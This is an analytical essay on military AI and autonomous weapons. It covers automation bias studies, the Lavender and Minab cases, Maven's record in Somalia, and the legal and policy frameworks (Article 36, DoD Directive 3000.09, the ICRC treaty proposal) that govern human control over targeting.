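Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Most experiments on these tendencies had been small, American and unrelated to war, so Horowitz and Kahn ran one with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

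Participants used features they had learned to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

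People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates how often they changed their answers when the adviser disagreed, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed and they had no reason to change. If the adviser disagreed in half of the rounds, as random errors would imply, and people switched only then, they did so in nearly half of those rounds.

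With AI advice, the switching rate depended on how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated a switching rate of 20 per cent at the bottom, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little are overconfident and trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more selective.

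Other factors had surprisingly small effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people switched answers by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. People who got every practice round right switched answers on the AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. A well-tested human analyst persuaded people more often than a well-tested AI did, so some of the switching is deference to advisers in general.

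The switching rate alone doesn't measure automation bias, because it counts changing a wrong answer on good advice the same as changing a right one on bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn also separately analysed the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with little AI background, and nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. The advice therefore did about as much harm as good for the people with little AI background.

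These results may not apply to a real battery crew. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when chance would give 2.5, so they had good reason to accept advice from any source, and no lives were at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because junior personnel do this kind of identification, but junior personnel have training. The experiment also didn't assign people a level of AI background, so it can't establish that teaching soldiers about AI would produce the same improvement. It does make the popular safeguard of giving control to a briefly trained person at a screen look weak.

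### Lavender

The best-known case of people approving machine-recommended targets in war is Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be fighters. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The six also said that officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists after a check of a few hundred names showed that it was correct about 90 per cent of the time.

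One of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of office work. If the 90 per cent accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking for a male voice would remove the women among them but hardly anyone else, because a male civil defence worker with a militant's nickname would still pass. This reviewer is close to the top row of the village table.

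The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target complies with the law and the military's own rules. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the military told journalists it had not vetted the lists thoroughly, but this statement came from the anonymous officers and contradicts the official reply.

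The two accounts are partly compatible, because officers can skip an independent examination that the rules require. The officers' account has some credibility because they agree with each other and were describing conduct that reflects badly on them. But outsiders have no records of how long the reviews took or how many names the reviewers rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because reviewers who catch the errors in a list that is 10 per cent wrong should reject about one name in ten.

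Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the ICRC, told Gault that people are most inclined to trust such systems when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, which he called "exactly the situation in which soldiers are in".

### The school in Minab

Tomahawk missiles hit the girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. People had chosen the building and aimed the missiles at it, and no autonomous weapon was involved. Several layers of human review failed to catch a mistake that anyone could have found with a web search.

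The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, reported that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two sources gave The Washington Post (2026) similar confirmation. A fence had separated the school from the neighbouring naval base by 2016. Satellite images showed new public entrances and a sports field, and the school had its own website, as Air Force Times noted.

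According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the site would have been on a list that Central Command had built over decades and military lawyers had examined, and reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But a reviewer who looks at a current photograph without an older one for comparison sees only some buildings next to a naval base, which matches the list.

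At least one analyst had the right information for years but had no way to take the school off the target list. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) cited public reporting that the analyst had questioned the target as early as 2019 and that the military kept revalidating it. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes this to a missed note and to computer systems that did not exchange data.

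Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reported for CNN that databases had flagged intelligence on Iranian targets as badly out of date. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the flags for what two sources called "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. If that is right, the software gave the warning a cautious designer would want, and people with the authority to stop chose to continue.

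AI's role, if any, is still unresolved. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources agreed. These accounts do not establish whether Maven suggested the school as a target, passed on an old entry, or was not involved. By mid-September the Pentagon had not released its findings.

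A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" by failing to verify the target. The US government rejected the mission's report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A finding of recklessness does not establish that the planners knew the building was a school, and nobody has published evidence that they did.

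Albergotti thinks AI would probably have caught the mistake, since it can compare years of images and search public websites. That is plausible, but someone would have had to ask it to check and then act on the answer. Reviewers also can't learn from mistakes they don't hear about. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

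### Why commanders approve less and set limits more

Jamming is the most direct reason commanders are giving up approval of each attack. A drone that has lost its link can't send a picture of its target or receive approval to attack. It can either return or follow instructions it received before launch. The drones over Zaporizhzhia and the one that Ukraine tested in Crimea flew on such instructions from the start.

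Speed matters most in defence. If a shell will land in a few seconds, someone who must approve each shot adds delay and very little thought. A C-RAM operator reportedly has half a second to decide. This argument against human approval is weaker for attacks, because an operator can usually take two minutes to check a truck on a road, although it may reach the trees in that time. But armies increasingly value speed in attacks too. According to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026, a specialised Russian command accelerated its "kill chain" against artillery and supply hubs behind the front, and organisation for speed is as important as the technology.

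The number of targets also limits how carefully people can review them. If 50 drones each find a possible target every five minutes, one operator gets ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each. This limit is partly a staffing decision, although armies often present it as unavoidable. Suppose Maven suggests 1,000 targets in a day and each deserves an hour of a trained analyst's attention. That takes 42 people working at all times, or about 126 in eight-hour shifts. The New York Times reports that the two American agencies that help to develop and verify targets have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the regional commands. A rich army can therefore review fixed targets seriously if it wants to, but it can't do the same for targets found by thousands of cheap drones in flight.

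The United States is planning for numbers of that kind. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise the command, though its planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't come. Each service will get its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). U.S. Southern Command, the regional headquarters for Latin America, had already founded a separate command of the same name in April (*Southcom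 establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Funding for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has grown faster than the group itself. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group in the 2027 budget, compared with the roughly $226 million it had previously received, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. All drone and counter-drone items in the request total nearly $74 billion.

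These figures show scale but are only indirect evidence of autonomy, since many of the drones may have pilots or carry no weapons. US policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Still, the new command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which is hard to do if each drone needs its own pilot.

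### Does a commander who sets the limits control the outcome?

Defenders of this shift argue that humans keep control but exercise it earlier, because the machine works within limits the commander has chosen. The road drone is a good test of this argument because its limits were sensible: military trucks only, on one stretch of road, for two hours under curfew.

With the 95 per cent accurate classifier from the earlier example, the drone's one attack has a 0.6 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle during the curfew. If the authorities evacuate the village, so that only one vehicle in twenty is military, the chance rises to 50 per cent even though the commander has changed nothing.

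The commander doesn't know at launch which of these nights it will be. Let $q$ be the probability of an evacuation, $\ell$ the probability that the force hears of it and recalls the drone in time, and $w_c$ and $w_e$ the chances of a wrongful attack under curfew and during an evacuation. The total risk is then

$$(1-q)\,w_c + q\,(1-\ell)\,w_e$$

If the chance of an evacuation is 2 per cent and the drone cannot be recalled, the risk is about 1.6 per cent. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the one night in fifty when the commander's beliefs about the road are wrong. A recall that works four times out of five would cut the total to about 0.8 per cent, while a classifier that made no errors on curfew nights would cut it only to 1 per cent.

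So the commander controls the outcome to the extent that the facts behind the limits stay true, or that somebody notices when they don't. A commander who can't maintain a link to the drone can still shorten its flight. If the evacuation might begin at any moment in the two hours, a drone that stays up throughout could search for targets among the evacuees for an hour on average before its time runs out. If the operator sends it for 20 minutes at a time and telephones the district authorities before each flight, the average falls to ten minutes. Flying this way takes more fuel and crew time, and the drone misses some trucks.

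Some limits also protect civilians better than others when circumstances change. Suppose the commander lets the drone attack only tanks, and the classifier mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. Even if only one vehicle in twenty were a tank during the evacuation, the chance that an attack was wrongful would be about 2 per cent instead of 50. But the limits that give a commander the most control often defeat the purpose of the mission. In this case, the ammunition travels by truck, so the drone would let it through to the brigade.

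Limiting the number of drones caps the damage, because a drone that destroys itself in its attack can attack only once. This is probably the most reliable control the commander has, but mass production removes it. If a headquarters sends 300 drones along every road in the district under the same template, and the authorities evacuate the district that night, many of the drones will make the same mistake at once. At a 50 per cent error rate, 300 attacks would hit about 150 civilian vehicles. A pilot who saw a family climb out of the first burning truck could warn the others, but drones without a link would all keep following an order that made sense only before the evacuation.

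## Would autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do?

Even a drone that might attack evacuees on a farm road could be the safer choice for civilians if soldiers watching the same road would kill more of them. Roboticists, lawyers and governments have argued about this since the 2000s, mostly from first principles. No published study has compared soldiers and autonomous weapons doing the same job.

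### The case that robots would do better

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, starts from how people behave in war and calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent of them said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Very angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to have mistreated noncombatants.

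A robot would not kill out of revenge, and it can hold its fire when unsure because it doesn't have to protect itself. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster. He thinks software could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that misled the crew of the Vincennes. A robot working alongside soldiers could record and report violations by anyone, and its presence might make the soldiers behave better.

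Arkin argues that a robot should follow the law of war better than people do, even if imperfectly, and that if it did, there might be a moral duty to use it. But in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects robots to reach this standard "not soon and not easily". He has in mind wars between states and narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

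The US government made a more practical case at the United Nations talks. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

- weapons that destroy or disable themselves when they are no longer needed
- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians
- better predictions of a strike's effects
- more accurate automatic targeting, which allows smaller warheads
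- less need to return fire at once in self-defence

Its example for the fourth is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Its example for the fifth is the use of microphones and computers to locate a gunman in less than a second, so troops under fire are less likely to shoot at the wrong house.

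These are real benefits, but most of them don't require a machine to choose the target. A person picked the bridge, and the microphones only tell soldiers where a shot came from. A remotely piloted robot also has no life to protect, so its pilot can wait just as an autonomous robot could. One American example, the CBU-105, does select targets. It is a bomb that releases smaller munitions that search for tanks and armoured vehicles, and it is probably much safer for civilians than scattering unguided bomblets over the same field. But being safer than a cruder weapon is a lower standard than being safer than a soldier who chooses each target.

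Arkin's survey evidence links anger to kicking people and breaking their property, but it doesn't measure how many civilians soldiers killed, or how many of those deaths were due to anger. If most civilian deaths come from bad information, a robot without anger but with the same information will prevent few of them.

### The case that they would do worse

Soldiers also have feelings that protect civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that robots would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from firing, and that a dictator could use them against crowds that troops might refuse to shoot. Arkin's own paper partly supports this, citing a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how that study reached its figure. But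 to the extent that soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with robots removes that reluctance as well as their anger.

Arkin lists reasons people kill civilians, including revenge, punishment, profit and the wish to eliminate future fighters, and notes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true of the software, but a commander who wants revenge on a village can still send robots there. The ethical governor would block the attack only if nobody had changed its prohibitions. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, though many massacres have happened because they obeyed. How much protection civilians would lose therefore depends on how often soldiers refuse, and there is no good figure for that.

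Drones' errors are also distributed differently from soldiers', because drones that share a classifier can all make the same mistake at once. Defenders of the drones fairly reply that one software update can correct the whole fleet, whereas every new recruit has to learn the lesson again. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and drones that fly without a link send back no pictures of what they hit. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* warns that AI may reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistake, so experience with soldiers is only a partial guide to what will go wrong.

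Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if all of Arkin's predictions were correct and robots killed fewer people. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but he still finds such targeting unethical. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) argues that critics needn't believe that humans are good, because the law of war was designed around human abilities and limitations. Human Rights Watch (2021) also appeals to ethics, human rights, accountability and security, as well as the law of war.

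### A platoon that fired on its own side

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) recalls a battle in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, a mistake that had nothing to do with cruelty.

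They hit two fellow Rangers. A bullet wounded one, and a ricochet nearly blinded the other. No civilians were hit. Ramos had air support, radios and elite troops, but he writes that he "still got it wrong."

An autonomous weapon would not have been tired, but it might well have fired too, because every source of information agreed. Three agreeing sources are weaker evidence than they seem if they influence one another. A sniper who has just heard that the enemy is closing in is more likely to take a moving figure for the enemy. Software that treated these reports as independent would therefore overestimate the strength of the evidence. A source that could have contradicted the others, such as a reliable position for every friendly soldier, would have helped.

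Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he wants a person to make the decision, at least in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and social cues to decide which, a kind of judgment he says AI does not make. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less to confuse them.

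His experience supports the first half of this proposal better than the second. It illustrates how a machine could catch a human error, but the human judgement he wants to keep failed that day. He may still be right that soldiers usually understand what is happening on a street better than software does. One shooting can't establish how often they do, and nobody records the times a soldier looked again and decided not to fire.

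Other well-known American mistakes also began with false beliefs about a target. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, describe the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, and the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. People made the decisions in both cases. The strikes are good evidence that human control doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that a machine would have avoided these mistakes.

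### Fewer deaths per attack, more attacks

Even if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes, they could kill more civilians by making attacks cheaper and therefore more common. If a force makes $N$ attacks, a share $e$ of them are wrongful, and each wrongful attack kills $k$ civilians on average, the number of civilians killed is

$$D = N \times e \times k$$

Suppose soldiers make 1,000 attacks, 10 per cent of them wrongful, and each wrongful attack kills one civilian.

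| Who attacks | Attacks | Wrongful | Civilians killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Robots, used as often | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Robots, used three times as often | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| Much better robots, used three times as often | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |

If robots kill half as many civilians per attack as soldiers do but carry out three times as many attacks, they kill 50% more civilians overall. Their manufacturer could still truthfully say that they are twice as safe as soldiers.

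Some evidence suggests that automation increases the number of attacks. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* reports that Israel used to run out of targets in its wars in Gaza, and that AI has eased this limit. Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months of the war that began in 2023, more than four times as many as in previous wars there. The number of attacks also depended on the war's aims and on how many bombs Israel had, so AI can't account for the whole increase. In the American war on Iran, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Some of those strikes would have happened without Maven, but nobody outside the military can say how many.

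More attacks don't always mean more deaths in the long run. If 3,000 precise attacks replace an artillery barrage, or end a war a year early, civilians may be better off. Arkin's and the American arguments mostly concern harm per attack, while many critics worry about total harm. Total harm depends on how governments respond to having a cheaper weapon, which can't be measured on a test range.

### American strikes in Somalia after AI arrived

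The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison concerns Project Maven, which analysed drone video. The 2018 US paper cited this analysis as a way to make commanders more aware of civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examined what happened in Somalia, for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes. Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

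Maven picked out objects and Americans decided what to strike, so the figures measure AI-assisted targeting by people, not how autonomous weapons perform. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
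| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were many more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

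The apparent increase in harm per strike could be due to chance. The shares correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and at least 31 out of 153. If the second number were exactly 31 and the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur more than a quarter of the time. The data are therefore compatible with Maven making each strike somewhat safer, somewhat more dangerous, or no different.

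Several other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2020). Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The looser rules also covered about nine months of the "before" period, so comparing the two periods wouldn't isolate even the effect of the rules.

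The counts also have weaknesses. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that researchers can attribute another country's strike to the United States when several militaries operate in the same area. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. Recording methods may therefore have changed during the second period.

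Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's part in a large enough sample of strikes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used it. This is a reasonable objection to claims that Maven is proven to protect civilians, but it isn't evidence that Maven killed them. The software was also primitive by today's standards. In unfamiliar terrain, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10, although those figures may not apply to Somalia, where much of their training video came from.

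The article includes a reply from Palantir, which makes Maven's main software platform, saying that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. According to Bot Mutiny, the article includes no reply from the Pentagon. US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, has said in general terms that it takes all allegations of civilian harm seriously. *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed* reported that the command has also stopped sharing its assessments of such harm.

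A strike in Syria illustrates how better sensors can add to the danger to civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software endangered civilians by correctly detecting their vehicle.

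### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would require soldiers and autonomous weapons to do the same missions, because a robot that hunts warships will kill fewer civilians than an infantry patrol in a town, whatever its software. Both should also have the same sensors, since a better camera could otherwise account for the whole difference. The comparison needs a third group, people who receive a machine's advice, because Ramos proposes this arrangement and automation bias could cancel some of its benefit.

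Finding out whether autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do would take data on many attacks. If soldiers strike wrongly 10 per cent of the time and robots 5 per cent, a study needs about 435 attacks of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, it needs about 4,700 of each. Castellanos-Jankiewicz counts two incidents in which autonomous weapons have killed people, the test near Bakhmut and the strike on Zaporizhzhia, which is far too few to estimate a rate. Comparing the number of deaths would take even more data, because a few strikes can account for most of them. In 2026, the United States accepted that two of its 2025 strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

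An army could start by testing the robot without letting it fire. The software would run alongside human pilots and record what it would have attacked, and reviewers would later establish what each object was. This would compare the software with pilots on the same scenes without endangering anyone. The test would not show how an enemy behaves once he knows that no person is watching, and reviewers would have trouble identifying people who were never attacked.

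Comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers also requires a record of their decisions, including decisions not to attack. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was a few metres away. US Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven, an AI system, helped identify targets for that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication AI had been used in this strike, and then that the command had "no way of knowing". If the command can't tell which strikes used AI, it can't compare them with those that didn't.

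Casualty counts should come from people who don't answer to the force using the weapons, and they need to be more precise than most are now. Airwars estimates that declared or likely American action in Somalia has killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The upper figure is nearly double the lower one, so a comparison of soldiers and robots could miss a halving of the error rate unless the uncertainty affects both alike.

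Even perfect counts of the dead wouldn't explain the deaths if investigators didn't know what the weapons were programmed to attack. Suppose an autonomous drone dives at an army truck and kills a farmer standing next to it. If its target profile was "military truck", it hit the right target, and the question is whether the force should have expected a bystander. If the profile was "man with a rifle" and the farmer was holding a spade, the classifier made a mistake. If the profile was "any person", the drone did what its owners programmed it to do. An investigator who doesn't know the profile can count the dead civilian but can't tell whether there was an error or whether better software would have prevented the death.

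Outsiders can measure deaths per attack if they know how many attacks there were, but they cannot measure the rate of mistakes. A force can exploit this by reporting how accurately a weapon selects people who fit the force's own target profile. If that profile is every adult man in a district, the civilians among them would not count as mistakes.

Soldiers also have hidden intentions, and some lie about them. But a soldier can explain afterwards what he thought he was shooting at, and witnesses can contradict him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. To get comparable evidence from a drone, investigators would need both a sealed log of its settings and the images its sensors recorded before the attack.

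## What do law and policy require, and who answers for a wrongful killing?

The law of war requires many states to examine a weapon's objective long before it kills anybody, but investigators usually learn the objective only afterwards, if they learn it at all. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that would break the law in all circumstances must not reach the battlefield. If it would do so only in some, the reviewers must attach conditions, such as allowing its use only at sea.

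Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 states have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to review their weapons. The United States and Israel never joined but review new weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that the duty binds states outside the treaty. Buchan thinks every state has at least a narrower duty, because the Geneva Conventions require all of them to "ensure respect" for the law of war. This duty begins only when a weapon is about to be used, whereas Article 36 applies while engineers are still studying it.

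### What a reviewer has to know

Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use. The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, since otherwise nobody can anticipate what it will do. For the road drone, the reviewers would need to know the target profile, the pictures used to train the classifier, the threshold, the fallbacks and where the army plans to use it. If they approve it for roads closed to civilians, a commander who knowingly sends it over an evacuation goes beyond the approval.

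A standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser can do this work. Buchan doubts that commanders could do it for complex AI, because they may not understand the test results and probably can't reach the engineers.

Even reviewers who can question the engineers may not learn how a drone's classifier tells soldiers from civilians, because the engineers may not know. Buchan writes that if nobody can explain this, the classifier's good record may be "more luck than judgement". That is a little harsh, because a long clean record in varied conditions is evidence of reliability, but an explanation would help reviewers judge whether the drone will behave the same way in a new place.

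Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts. If they can't show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to restrict it to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it if such limits don't work. A system is not secure, for example, if an enemy can alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Most learned classifiers would probably fail this standard if it were applied strictly.

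The review includes sensors and software that a weapon needs in order to attack. Buchan would also include systems such as Lavender, which only recommend targets, because they directly affect an army's ability to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review software like Maven.

States usually keep their weapons reviews secret, so people living under a drone can't find out whether anybody reviewed it. France has suggested that states exchange information about their review procedures, but this wouldn't reveal what the reviews found.

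### When the software changes after the review

According to the ICRC, a state must carry out a new review if a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Buchan also says that "material" changes require a new review, but disagrees with states and scholars who want to review AI weapons continuously. Australia, for example, plans to keep reviewing an autonomous weapon throughout its life. The table applies these tests to the road drone.

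| Change to the road drone | Effect on what it attacks | New review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lighter frame that saves fuel | None | No |
| "Any vehicle" added to the target menu | Adds civilian vehicles | Yes |
| Classifier retrained on striped trucks | Unknown until somebody tests it | Yes, by the ICRC's test |
| Threshold lowered from 0.90 to 0.70 | More army trucks, and more tractors | Probably |
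| Classifier that keeps learning in flight | May change during a mission | Needed, but impossible in time |

If the contractor updates the classifier every week, reviewing each version means 52 reviews a year for one weapon. If the lawyers review only material changes, somebody has to decide which changes to send them, and an engineer may regard a lower threshold as routine tuning. The lawyers could approve a range, such as thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 for three named target classes, and require a new review for anything outside it. This would not help with a classifier that learns in flight, because the lawyers would have to approve everything it might learn.

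Buchan thinks a change in a state's legal obligations also requires a new review. If states agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons, those that joined would have to re-examine the drones they already own.

### The American directive

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

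Under the directive, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. American officials describe "appropriate" as a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander who chooses the road, hours and class of target for a drone may have exercised enough judgment.

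The directive requires testing to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or request the operator's input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the department must test it again.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision. Some weapons don't need this approval:

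- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, by hitting objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by hitting objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

An uncrewed aircraft in the first group keeps its exemption only if it does not start selecting new targets when it loses its communications link. This condition addresses the kind of fallback that could replace the road drone's objective. The road drone would need senior approval because it attacks without supervision.

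The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, even one that attacks people. When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

The 2023 text appears to have still been in force in July 2026, when Tan argued that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than overhaul them. A new definition could change which weapons need senior approval. If the new Autonomous Warfare Command buys many types of drone quickly, the three officials will have more weapons to review, and the department will have more reason to use the waiver.

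Suppliers can add their own limits. Anthropic's rules gave it grounds to ban the Russian freelancers who were using Claude to build a drone swarm. A company that sells software to an army could likewise contractually forbid the buyer from loading "person" as a target class. But the company must be able to detect a breach, which is much harder when the software runs on a disconnected drone than on the company's own computers. The buyer can also look for a less demanding supplier.

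### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants new rules in addition to reviews, because states disagree about what the existing law requires. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out a treaty in two tiers. It would ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons it would impose limits:

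- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature
- **Place, time and scale:** a restricted area, a restricted duration and a restricted number of strikes
- **Situation:** only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- **Supervision:** a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time, or a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon where this isn't possible

The last of these limits allows some drones that fly without a link. The rules would apply to the weapons in the earlier examples roughly as follows.

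| Weapon | Would the ICRC's rules permit it? |
| --- | --- |
| A warship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew watches | Yes, if no civilian aircraft or ships are near |
| The Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut, as their maker described them | No, because they attacked people |
| The Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia | No, because it flew over a city and probably sought civilian fuel tanks |
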